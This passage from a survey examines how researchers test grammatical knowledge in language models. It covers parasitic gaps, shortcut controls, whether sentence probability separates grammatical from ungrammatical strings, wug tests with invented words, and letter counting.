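| Original without the ambiguous ones | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New, companion paper | 10 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| New, *Exploring Gaps in the APS* | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Removing the ambiguity helped a little, but new sentences made a large difference. Ten sets are too few to establish much, and the improvement in the direct comparison could be due to chance. The result with 33 sets is stronger. The average interaction was 5.17 bits, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 times.

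Pistotti and colleagues also compared "who" with "that", keeping everything else the same. When the subject contained a gap, "who" made a gap after the main verb 2.61 bits less surprising and a full object there 1.32 bits more surprising, an interaction of 3.93 bits. When the subject had no gap, the effects were 3.50 and 4.22 bits, an interaction of 7.72. GPT-2 therefore still predicted a gap after the main verb when the subject already contained one, but only about half as strongly.

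They interpret these results as showing robust knowledge of how fillers license gaps. That seems right for the gap after the main verb, but the results less clearly show knowledge of parasitic gaps. A model that merely expected a gap somewhere after "who" might behave similarly. The baseline is also awkward, because a sentence that starts with "The investigators know that the story about is likely" is already ungrammatical before the main verb. Wilcox and colleagues used a different type of parasitic gap, as in "I know who the nurse admitted after she inspected yesterday", and found that the filler had no effect on GPT-2's surprisal at the second gap. The retests weaken the evidence that GPT-2 fails on parasitic gaps, but they do not show that a model could learn them from as little text as a child hears.

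GPT-4, a larger model, did better at a different task. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that its judgements of parasitic gaps were almost perfect in English and good in Norwegian. The model gave these judgements in answer to questions, so they are not directly comparable with surprisals.

### Making sure that a model without syntax fails

If a model with no knowledge of syntax can pass a test, passing it is not evidence of syntactic knowledge. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) argue that researchers must show for every test that such a model fails, and that they often skip this check. The check is more important when test sentences are generated from templates, because templates make sentences unnaturally regular in ways a model can exploit.

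To illustrate the danger, Kodner and Gupta repeated a 2019 experiment by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen. The experiment was based on priming, the psychological effect in which people process a sentence structure more easily when they have just met it. Prasad and colleagues trained LSTMs further on 20 sentences of one type, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers". Surprisal then fell more for new sentences of the same type than for other types, such as "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers". The researchers concluded that the networks represented the difference in structure.

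Kodner and Gupta first gave the test to an n-gram model that used sequences of up to four words. This model cannot represent the structure of a clause, yet it showed the same effect for six of the seven sentence types. One reason may be that sentences about things like the cake often contain the sequence "that the", whereas those about the baker do not.

They then repeated the further training of the original LSTMs with the words in each of the 20 sentences scrambled. These networks also showed the effect for six of the seven types. The LSTMs had already learned from ordinary text, so they could have known a good deal about syntax, although the paper's summary describes this as a model trained on scrambled inputs. The scrambling shows that the words were enough to produce the effect without their order. The original researchers had made all their sentences plausible, so each type tended to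 contain similar kinds of words.

Both effects were smaller than the original one. Kodner and Gupta object that the test counted any reliable difference as a success, however small, so the original researchers could have drawn the same conclusion from either baseline. The larger effect in the intact LSTMs might still reflect some syntax, but Kodner and Gupta favour the explanation that it might result from word order and vocabulary acting together.

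Minimal pairs can still have this problem. Marvin and Linzen included pairs such as "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", where "ever" requires a negative word like "no". Their 5-gram model chose the right sentence only 6 per cent of the time, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". When the sentences contained a relative clause, the more common sequences happened to favour the right answer, and the score rose to 60 per cent. Both results reflect the frequency of short phrases, so an LSTM's score on the same pairs is hard to interpret. In the tests of agreement across a phrase or clause, the 5-gram model scored 50 per cent, the chance level expected of a model that uses only short sequences.

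The available controls deal with different shortcuts, and each leaves others open.

| Control | Shortcut it rules out | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An n-gram model scores at chance | Relying on familiar short phrases | Associating words that are far apart |
| Random content words | Guessing the subject from meaning | Copying the first noun's number |
| All four combinations of singular and plural | Always copying the nearest noun or choosing one verb form | Copying the first noun's number |
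| Both verbs in sentences with an object relative clause | Using one of those nouns for every verb | A rule that fits only this sentence pattern |
| The two-by-two design | Preferring common words | Expecting a gap anywhere after "who" |
| Gaps inside islands | Expecting a gap anywhere after "who" | Losing track of "who" in complicated phrases |

Combining the controls makes it harder to explain a model's success by a shortcut. A model that passed the agreement tests in every row would need a rule that works with nonsense words, handles both verbs in the sentence about the farmer, and does not depend on short phrases. Hu and colleagues combined controls in their 34 test suites from 2020. Most suites use a two-by-two design and require several inequalities to hold at once, which lowers the average chance score to about 25 per cent. 5-gram models also score at chance on most suites. In five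 suites, the researchers added phrases before the critical words to test whether this would disrupt a model's predictions.

Kodner and Gupta also considered using completely separate sets of words for training, priming and testing, but a model cannot process words that were not in its training data, and sentences need common words such as "the". They suggest instead embedding difficult sentences in practical tasks, such as answering questions about a text. If correct answers required syntax, a model that gave them could be treated as having syntax for practical purposes. However, question-answering tasks also have well-known shortcuts, and researchers have had to build special datasets to rule those shortcuts out.

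## What sentence probabilities show about grammar

Researchers who use minimal pairs assume that a model with knowledge of grammar should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some linguists reject this assumption. They argue that an ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one, and that a model learns from its training only what is likely. If they are right, controls for shortcuts don't help, because researchers are measuring the wrong quantity.

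### The objection from likelihood

In 1957, Chomsky contrasted the grammatical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, which are ungrammatical. Both sequences are improbable. He predicted that ranking word sequences by their statistical resemblance to English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones "scattered throughout the list".

Chomsky's sentence is now famous and occurs in many texts, so a fair test needs a new one. Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical version is about eight times as probable. But GPT-2 also gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times as probable.

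*Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) argues that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to large language models. Katzir asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". The subject is "duck", so only "destroys" is grammatical, but GPT-4 chose "are". This example is weaker than Katzir's general argument, because "better" could mean more likely, and an answer to a question does not reveal the probabilities of the two words. The main claim is that any judgement a language model makes rests on likelihood, so a later model that answered correctly would still lack the distinction.

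Katzir adds that people who make an agreement error often correct it when they reread the sentence, because they know the rule and only failed to apply it. Katzir argues that a model's errors, by contrast, always reflect what it has learned, so more time would not help. For instance, GPT-3.5 failed to interpret "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" and failed again when Katzir told it to think longer. Newer models work through problems in writing before they answer, which weakens the argument about time but not the one about likelihood.

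In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use two sentences from a 2025 essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox to show that models do not always give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, although people often make this error when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The other sentence is longer and grammatical but says something unusual, that the key had rusted so badly nobody could get it into the keyhole. GPT-2's probabilities for the two differ by a factor of 146 trillion. Wang and colleagues write that the grammatical sentence is the more probable one, but this is almost certainly a slip, because it would contradict their point and because the grammatical sentence has 18 words to the other's nine. The factor is about 47 bits, or roughly 5 bits for each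 additional word, as one would expect if the longer sentence were less probable, so much of the gap probably comes from length.

In 2024, Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also objected to minimal pairs, because people can judge a sentence without seeing another one for comparison.

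### Messages and errors

In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues reply with a simple theory of how text comes about. Someone has a message to express, and either follows the rules of the language or makes an error. The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways in which this process could produce it:

P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message, and g is 1 if the speaker expresses it correctly and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message, P(g | m) is the probability that they do so correctly (g = 1) or incorrectly (g = 0), and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s.

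Hu and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming that each message has only one correct string. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, so they count as two messages, each combining a meaning with a choice of wording. A string is grammatical if it is the correct string for some message, and ungrammatical otherwise. Ungrammatical strings still have some probability because people produce them by mistake. Some linguistic theories would give them a probability of zero, but a language model never does, and it must be able to process users' mistakes.

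The theory also needs a model of errors. An error is a small step away from the correct string, such as writing "is" for "are". Suppose each step has a small probability ε, and K different errors are possible at each step. The probability that a message comes out as one particular string, d errors away from the correct one, is then

P(s | m) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K)ᵈ

If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, people express a message correctly 99 per cent of the time. Each string one error away has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and each string two errors away about 1 in 100 million.

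Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that start with "The" or "A", continue with "moon" or "moons" and end with "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical, and the other five can only be errors. "A moon emerge", for example, is one error away from "A moon emerges" and two from the other grammatical strings, so it is most likely a faulty version of "A moon emerges".

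The theory defines a minimal pair more strictly than usual. One sentence must be the correct string for a message, and the other must be an ungrammatical string that is one error away and was almost certainly meant to express the same message. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", but people talk about one moon much more often than about several, so it forms a minimal pair only with "The moon emerges".

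Hu and colleagues apply the definition a little less strictly. They count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, pairing each grammatical string with every ungrammatical string that differs from it by one step. But an ungrammatical string can have only one almost certain message, so the five ungrammatical strings can form at most five pairs. GPT-2's preference for "The moon emerge" over "The moons emerge" counts as a failure only if the extra pairs are included.

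### How the message cancels out

The grammatical sentence in a minimal pair contains no errors, so its probability is about (1 − ε) × P(m). The ungrammatical one contains a single error, so its probability is about (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m). Dividing the first by the second removes the probability of the message:

P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical) ≈ K/ε

With ε at 0.01 and K at 100, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times more probable, a difference of about 13 bits. The ratio is the same for a common message about a cabinet and a rare one about a sarcophagus. It is always above 1, so a model that matched the statistics of real text would assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in such a pair.

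If the sentences express different messages, the ratio also depends on how common those messages are:

P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical) ≈ (K/ε) × P(message of the grammatical one) / P(message of the ungrammatical one)

Suppose a grammatical sentence expresses a message with a probability of 10⁻¹², while an ungrammatical one is a faulty version of a message with a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the error has a probability of 1/10,000, the ungrammatical sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. That makes it 100 times more probable than the grammatical one, even for a model that has learned exactly how rare errors are.

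The same reasoning explains GPT-2's result for the moons. With the same values of ε and K, "The moon emerge" would be more probable than "The moons emerge" if messages about one moon were more than 10,000 times as common as messages about several. Katzir's two words also belong to different messages, since "are" could begin many ordinary statements, while "destroys" is an odd thing to say of a duck. A fairer test would compare "is" with "are", or "destroys" with "destroy".

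The ratio of 10,000 only illustrates the formula, and real ratios can be much smaller. Futrell gives a ratio of about 3.25 for "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The error model treats all K errors as equally likely, but a plural verb after "cabinets" is a particularly common error. The pair also doesn't meet the strict definition, because the second sentence could be a faulty version of "The key to the cabinets is rusty".

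GPT-2's result for "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" is harder to reconcile with the theory. If people make errors 1 per cent of the time, a single error should lower a string's log probability by at least 6.6 bits. Reversing the sentence takes several errors, yet it lowered the log probability by only 3 bits. The error model does not seem to describe GPT-2's probabilities for strings so unlike ordinary text, unless the reversed string happens to resemble some more probable sentence.

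### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a version of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair will be correlated, because both depend on the same message. If probability depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same probability, near zero. The correlation should also weaken as the meanings of the two sentences diverge. To measure the difference in meaning, the researchers turned each sentence into a vector using a separate model trained to place similar meanings close together. They then sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between the two sentences' vectors.

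Both parts of the prediction largely held in both languages. The data included deliberately implausible sentences, so the pattern was not limited to commonplace messages. But the correlation provides little evidence about grammar, because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words. A model that only counted word frequencies would also give them correlated probabilities.

The second prediction is more demanding because it involves human judgements. Hu and colleagues assume that the acceptability of a sentence depends on how plausible its message is and how well the sentence expresses it. Within a minimal pair, the plausibility cancels out:

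acceptability(s) − acceptability(s′) ≈ weight × cost of the error

The difference in log probability depends on the same penalty, so pairs with a larger difference should also differ more in human ratings. The English ratings covered sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ratings covered examples from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. The sentences in some published pairs had little in common, such as a sentence about apples and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", so the researchers removed the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

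The differences correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation generally weakened as the meanings of the two sentences diverged. In Chinese there was no clear sign of this, perhaps because the set had only 213 pairs before the removals and their meanings varied less. Hu and colleagues also suspect that their Chinese model of sentence meaning was less accurate.

The third prediction concerns the threshold that Leivada and colleagues demanded. When researchers mix sentences from many pairs, differences between messages should often outweigh differences in grammar. For example, in the table of invented figures for the keys, the ungrammatical version always has 3 bits more surprisal than the grammatical one.

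| | Grammatical ("are") | Ungrammatical ("is") |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … on the table | 33 bits | 36 bits |
| The keys to the sarcophagus … on the table | 43 bits | 46 bits |

In both pairs, the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But no surprisal threshold can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, because the grammatical sentence about the sarcophagus has a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical one about the cabinet.

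Researchers measure separation with the AUC, the area under a curve that summarises results for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores better than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The table contains four such pairs, and the grammatical sentence scores better in three, so the AUC is 0.75.

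In the English data, Hu and colleagues found no AUC above 0.75, although the same models chose the right sentence in about 80 per cent of minimal pairs. Wang and colleagues report similar gaps in Dutch and Chinese, using the average log probability per token.

| Model | Dutch: pairs correct | Dutch: AUC | Chinese: pairs correct | Chinese: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% | 0.58 | 59% | 0.55 |
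| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 0.62 | 65% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 0.61 | 61% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 0.63 | 62% | 0.58 |

On a set of unpaired Russian sentences, these models had an AUC of only 0.44 to 0.47, so the ungrammatical sentences scored slightly better. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' theory if the ungrammatical sentences happen to express more common messages. But almost any AUC for unpaired sentences would be consistent with the theory, so poor separation is only weak evidence for it.

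No threshold on uncorrected probabilities can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones unless the model gives every ungrammatical string a probability of exactly zero. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so no more than 10 billion strings can have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or higher. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no longest one. If an ungrammatical string has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, nearly all grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than it is. The same argument applies to any other probability above zero.

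Hu and colleagues find the poor separation puzzling because language models almost always produce grammatical text. They connect this to theoretical results showing that generating sentences of an unknown language is much easier than identifying the language. Their own theory offers a simpler explanation. How often a model produces ungrammatical text depends on the total probability of all ungrammatical strings, which is about ε. If ε were 0.01, about 99 per cent of the sentences the model generates would be grammatical, even if many individual ungrammatical strings were more probable than many grammatical ones.

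### Corrections for length and word frequency

A threshold is impossible only for raw probabilities, and researchers have long tried to correct these for influences unrelated to grammar. The simplest correction divides the log probability by the number of words or tokens, so that a sentence does not score badly just because it is long. This does not help with the sarcophagus example, because all four sentences about the keys have nine words.

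Another correction, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, also takes word frequency into account:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log P_freq(s)) / N

P_freq(s) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, and N is the length of the sentence. SLOR measures how much more probable the average word is in its context than its frequency alone would suggest. Suppose that "is" and "are" are equally frequent, and that the frequencies come to 72 bits in the cabinet sentence and 82 in the sarcophagus sentence, because "sarcophagus" is 10 bits rarer than "cabinet".

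| Sentence | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal per word | Surprisal from frequency alone | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet, "are" | 33 | 3.67 | 72 | 4.33 |
| cabinet, "is" | 36 | 4.00 | 72 | 4.00 |
| sarcophagus, "are" | 43 | 4.78 | 82 | 4.33 |
| sarcophagus, "is" | 46 | 5.11 | 82 | 4.00 |

A SLOR threshold of 4.2 now separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The correction works perfectly here because the rarity of "sarcophagus" accounts for the whole difference between the two messages.

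Real sentences also differ in other ways, and a correction can even make matters worse. If X is a sentence's log probability and Y is its frequency score, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

where σ is the standard deviation and ρ the correlation between the two. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 bits for X and 12 for Y. With a correlation of 0.9, subtracting Y reduces the spread to about 5 bits, so differences in grammar become easier to see. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread grows to about 11 bits.

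Hu and colleagues compared raw log probability with four corrections. Two were SLOR and the average log probability. A third subtracted the frequency score without dividing by length, and the fourth compared the model with a process that chooses every token with equal probability. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this last correction adds 15.6 bits to the score for each token. A typical token in context has a much lower surprisal, so longer sentences get an unfair advantage.

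The average and SLOR worked best, but neither brought the AUC above 0.75. Neither can correct for an implausible message. For example, "The laptop bought the teacher", from a later paper by Leivada and others, is short and uses fairly common words, but hardly anyone would say it.

Corrected probabilities look better in comparisons with human ratings, which Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews. In 2017, Jey Han Lau and colleagues collected ratings for sentences in several languages, including some that they had damaged by machine-translating them into another language and back. With SLOR, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings. In 2020, Lau and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with BERT and XLNet, two models that use the text on both sides of a word. The best correction for these models was a penalised log probability:

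PenLP = log P(s) / ((5 + N)/6)^0.8

This corrects for length less strongly than an average does. When a sentence grows from 9 to 18 words, the divisor in an average doubles, but this one rises only from 1.97 to 2.93. In a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues, the corrected probabilities of several models that process both text and images correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.79.

These correlations are compatible with poor separation of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Ratings and probabilities both depend partly on whether a sentence makes sense, so some of the agreement may come from meaning. The ratings are also continuous, whereas calculating the AUC requires labelling every sentence as either grammatical or ungrammatical. Lappin leaves open whether grammaticality is itself a matter of degree. If it is, there may be no sharp boundary at which to set a threshold.

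### What critics can still dispute

The derivation depends on several assumptions besides the error model, including that the error rate varies little from one message to another. Hu and colleagues identify a likely exception in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, such as Katzir's sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog. People may make more errors in these than in simple sentences, so a smaller difference in probability would not necessarily mean that a model knew the rule less well.

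The assumption that each message has one correct string looks less realistic but may cause fewer problems. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, discusses how a model divides probability among different forms of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". If a message had ten equally common wordings, each would get a tenth of its probability. The probability of a faulty version of one wording would also be a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, so the ratio within a minimal pair would not change. The division distorts a comparison only if the two sentences are based on different wordings.

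A more serious limitation is that the theory describes text, not how a model works. It shows that a model that had accurately learned the statistics of text would favour the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. But a model could also learn part of those statistics from short phrases, as 5-gram models do, so Katzir's objection partly stands. The theory has separate variables for the message and the error, but a model outputs a single probability, which does not show whether the model represents them separately. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a separate signal in the activations and found some evidence of one.

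In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada and others accept that probabilities reflect grammar, but ask whether a difference in probability always indicates a difference in grammaticality. Even on Hu and colleagues' account, "He went to the store" should be much more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical. A researcher who saw only the two probabilities could not tell whether the less probable sentence contained an error or just an uncommon name. Minimal pairs can test whether a model follows a known rule, but they cannot by themselves reveal what the rules are, because someone has to establish beforehand which sentence is ungrammatical.

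Researchers also have to decide whether two sentences express the same message, and the strict definition of a minimal pair makes it easy to excuse a model's failure. If a model assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence, someone defending the claim that models know grammar can always reply that the messages differed. This reply is convincing in the moons example, because there is independent reason to think that people rarely discuss several moons. If the reply were accepted without such a reason, the claim would be impossible to refute.

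Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge one sentence at a time. The people who rated the sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* did so, and their ratings still tracked the differences in probability. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test must suit the test-taker. If so, a low AUC may show only that string probability is a poor way to test a model on single sentences. But their reply does not show that a model could judge single sentences with a better method.

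People's judgements of a single sentence can also vary with context. Lappin describes experiments in which reading other text first raised low ratings and lowered high ones, compared with ratings of the same sentences alone, even when the text was unrelated. A fixed threshold on the rating scale could therefore classify the same sentence differently depending on what people had just read.

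## Tests with invented words, spelling and sound

Minimal pairs usually consist of ordinary words, so a model may score the grammatical sentence higher partly because most of that sentence appeared in its training data. To make memory a less likely explanation, researchers can invent words that occur in no text, or ask about something the model's input does not show, such as a word's spelling or sound.

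### The wug test

In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature, told them it was a "wug", and asked what two of them would be. The children answered "wugs". Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, cite this as showing that knowledge of word forms must be at least partly abstract, since the children had never encountered the word before.

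"Wug" now appears in many texts about linguistics, so anyone who tests a language model needs to invent new words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that memory cannot explain a correct answer about a word that was not in the model's training data. However, memory of the word's parts could still explain it. A model splits "friquish" into tokens, and if the last one is "ish", the training data may have contained "ish" followed by "ness" thousands of times.

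Invented words also resemble real ones, often by design. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) created words for a multilingual wug test by changing the first consonant of existing words. A model could do well by treating each new word like the real word it came from. Accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is, perhaps because larger communities produce more text to learn from.

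A model can learn a pattern without extending it to new words as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares transformers with results from 107 Spanish speakers, who saw two forms of an invented verb and produced a third. The stems changed in unfamiliar ways, for example from "bus-" to "but-". The transformers learned an irregular pattern found in real Spanish verbs, but none handled the invented verbs as the speakers did.

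### Rules or analogy

A child who says "wugs" may be applying a rule that adds "-s" to nouns, or may be forming the plural by analogy with "bugs", "mugs" and "rugs". Rules and analogy predict the same answers for regular patterns, including subject-verb agreement, so a correct answer cannot show which of them a speaker or a model uses.

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a less regular pattern, the way English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary more. "Sensitive" becomes "sensitivity", but "manipulative" usually becomes "manipulativeness".

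The researchers studied GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They used a program to generate 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each of the two possible nouns, such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness", and counted the more probable noun as GPT-J's choice. They repeated this with 12 prompts, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", which gave 600 choices for each ending.

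To find out what kind of process might produce these choices, Hofmann and colleagues trained two much simpler models on the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The rule-based one, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts with individual pairs of words and merges similar ones into increasingly general rules. It rates each rule by how reliably it works, and applies the most reliable one that fits a new word. The analogy-based one, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores all the pairs and compares the new adjective with each of them:

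support for -ness = sum over stored adjectives that take -ness of (similarity to the new adjective × weight)

It calculates the support for "-ity" in the same way and chooses the ending with more support. One version gives every stored word a weight of 1, and the other weights each word by the number of times it occurs in the Pile. The rule-based model also has these two versions.

The models form different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". Both rule-based versions choose "pepulativity", because their most reliable matching rule adds "-ity" after "-tive". The analogy model makes the same choice when it counts each word once, because 88 adjectives in "-lative" have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 have one in "-ness". But "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". When the analogy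 model counts every occurrence, it therefore chooses "pepulativeness", as GPT-J does.

The next table gives the share of choices on which each model agreed with GPT-J.

| Ending of the invented adjective | Rules, each word counted once | Rules, every occurrence counted | Analogy, each word counted once | Analogy, every occurrence counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
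| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

As expected, either rules or analogy could explain the results for the regular endings. For the variable endings, the analogy model that counts every occurrence fitted best, and Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy.

The margins are small, however. For "-ive", the best analogy model beat the best rule-based one by 2.6 percentage points, or about 16 of the 600 choices, and the difference was not statistically significant. The analogy model that counts each word once did worse than both rule-based versions on both variable endings, so the results favour one particular combination of analogy and frequency, not analogy in general. The best model still disagreed with GPT-J on about three choices in ten. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable,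 because the simpler models give one answer per adjective while GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt.

### Frequent words and the limits of the inference

Hofmann and colleagues also had an argument based on real words. According to traditional theories, a speaker who has a rule for forming "selfishness" does not need to store the word, so its frequency should make no difference. To test this, they took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

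confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that does not)

The researchers compared nouns that occur more than 100 times with nouns that occur at most ten times. GPT-J's confidence was higher for the frequent nouns with all ten adjective endings and every prompt. The difference was largest for endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete most. They concluded that GPT-J does not handle any of the endings by rule, not even "-ish".

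That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model trained to predict text will learn which words are frequent, however it handles new ones. GPT-J could have stored "selfishness" and still apply a rule to "friquish". The paper mentions that a model might memorise examples but generalise only by rules, and a frequency effect on known words cannot exclude this. The invented words are better evidence, but they count only against the rules that the Minimal Generalization Learner found. Rules that used more of the word, or that applied with a certain probability, might have matched GPT-J just as well.

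Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns and used the majority choice for each adjective as the standard. The analogy model that counts each word once came closest, matching the majority on 76 per cent of adjectives in "-ive" and 64 per cent of those in "-ous". GPT-J matched it on 63 and 50 per cent, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on only 44 and 40 per cent. The researchers inferred that people generalise from the words they know, regardless of how often they meet each one, while language models depend too much on frequency.

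But the 11 people barely agreed with one another, so their majority answer is a poor standard. The 2024 preprint of the study reports agreement of 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous", where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's 40 per cent means it matched the majority on 20 of 50 words, and someone guessing would do that badly or worse about one time in ten. GPT-4 also had a different task, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities and the researchers had to ask the model which noun it preferred. For the "-ive" adjectives, none of the four simpler models predicted GPT-4's answers more than half the time, so they do little to explain how it chose.

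### Evidence about rules from inside the models

Models without any abstractions can also look as if they had some. In a 2026 study, Jian and Manning followed GPT-2 through its training and found that it distinguished classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, before it distinguished the verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that it learns abstract classes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski then simulated learners that memorise each verb separately and share no information between verbs. In the simplest of them, the estimate for each verb moves steadily from ignorance to the truth:

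estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities for all next words + α × the verb's true probabilities

Here α rises from 0 to 1 as the learner gains experience. The classes separated first in this learner too in 85 per cent of the simulations, mainly because of how Jian and Manning had measured the two kinds of difference. They counted any consistent difference between classes, however small, but counted differences within a class only if they reached a fixed size.

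Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked at the models' activations instead. They took words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb, averaged the vectors for each use, and split each average into parts:

average vector = overall average + word part + class part + combination part

Suppose the vectors had only one entry, and its average value was 5 for "walk" as a noun, 9 for "walk" as a verb, 3 for "run" as a noun and 5 for "run" as a verb. The overall average is 5.5. "Walk" and the verbs each average 7, which is 1.5 higher. If the effects of word and class simply added up, "walk" as a verb would have the value 5.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.5. Its actual value is 9, and the remaining 0.5 is specific to that combination of word and class.

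In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the word part made up 66 to 85 per cent of this variation, the class part 4 to 8 per cent, and the combination part 10 to 24 per cent. The combination part also carried information about class. In the larger model of each family, a probing classifier could use it to tell noun uses from verb uses with at least 90 per cent accuracy (chance was 50 per cent).

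These models therefore encode a general difference between nouns and verbs as well as details about individual words, so a strict choice between rules and stored examples seems less natural. But the study did not test which of these two kinds of information the models use, and it did not examine "-ity" and "-ness". The evidence that GPT-J forms "pepulativeness" by analogy is still behavioural.

### Letters that the model never receives

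A language model receives a word such as "strawberry" only as token numbers, which do not show its spelling. To answer a question about spelling correctly, the model must therefore use information it picked up in training. Models also split words into tokens differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five.

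A well-known test is to ask how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers published in March, language models failed this test "until recently". Small open models still fail at such tasks. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters with about 33 per cent accuracy, the same as random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, typically 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible numbers.

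The models have information about letters that these answers do not reveal. The same study traces the problem to later layers, which suppress letter information that earlier layers had encoded. Researchers already knew that token vectors contain such information. In *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald used probing classifiers to recover the letters of tokens from several models. This worked for different letters and positions, for rare and common tokens, and for several alphabets.

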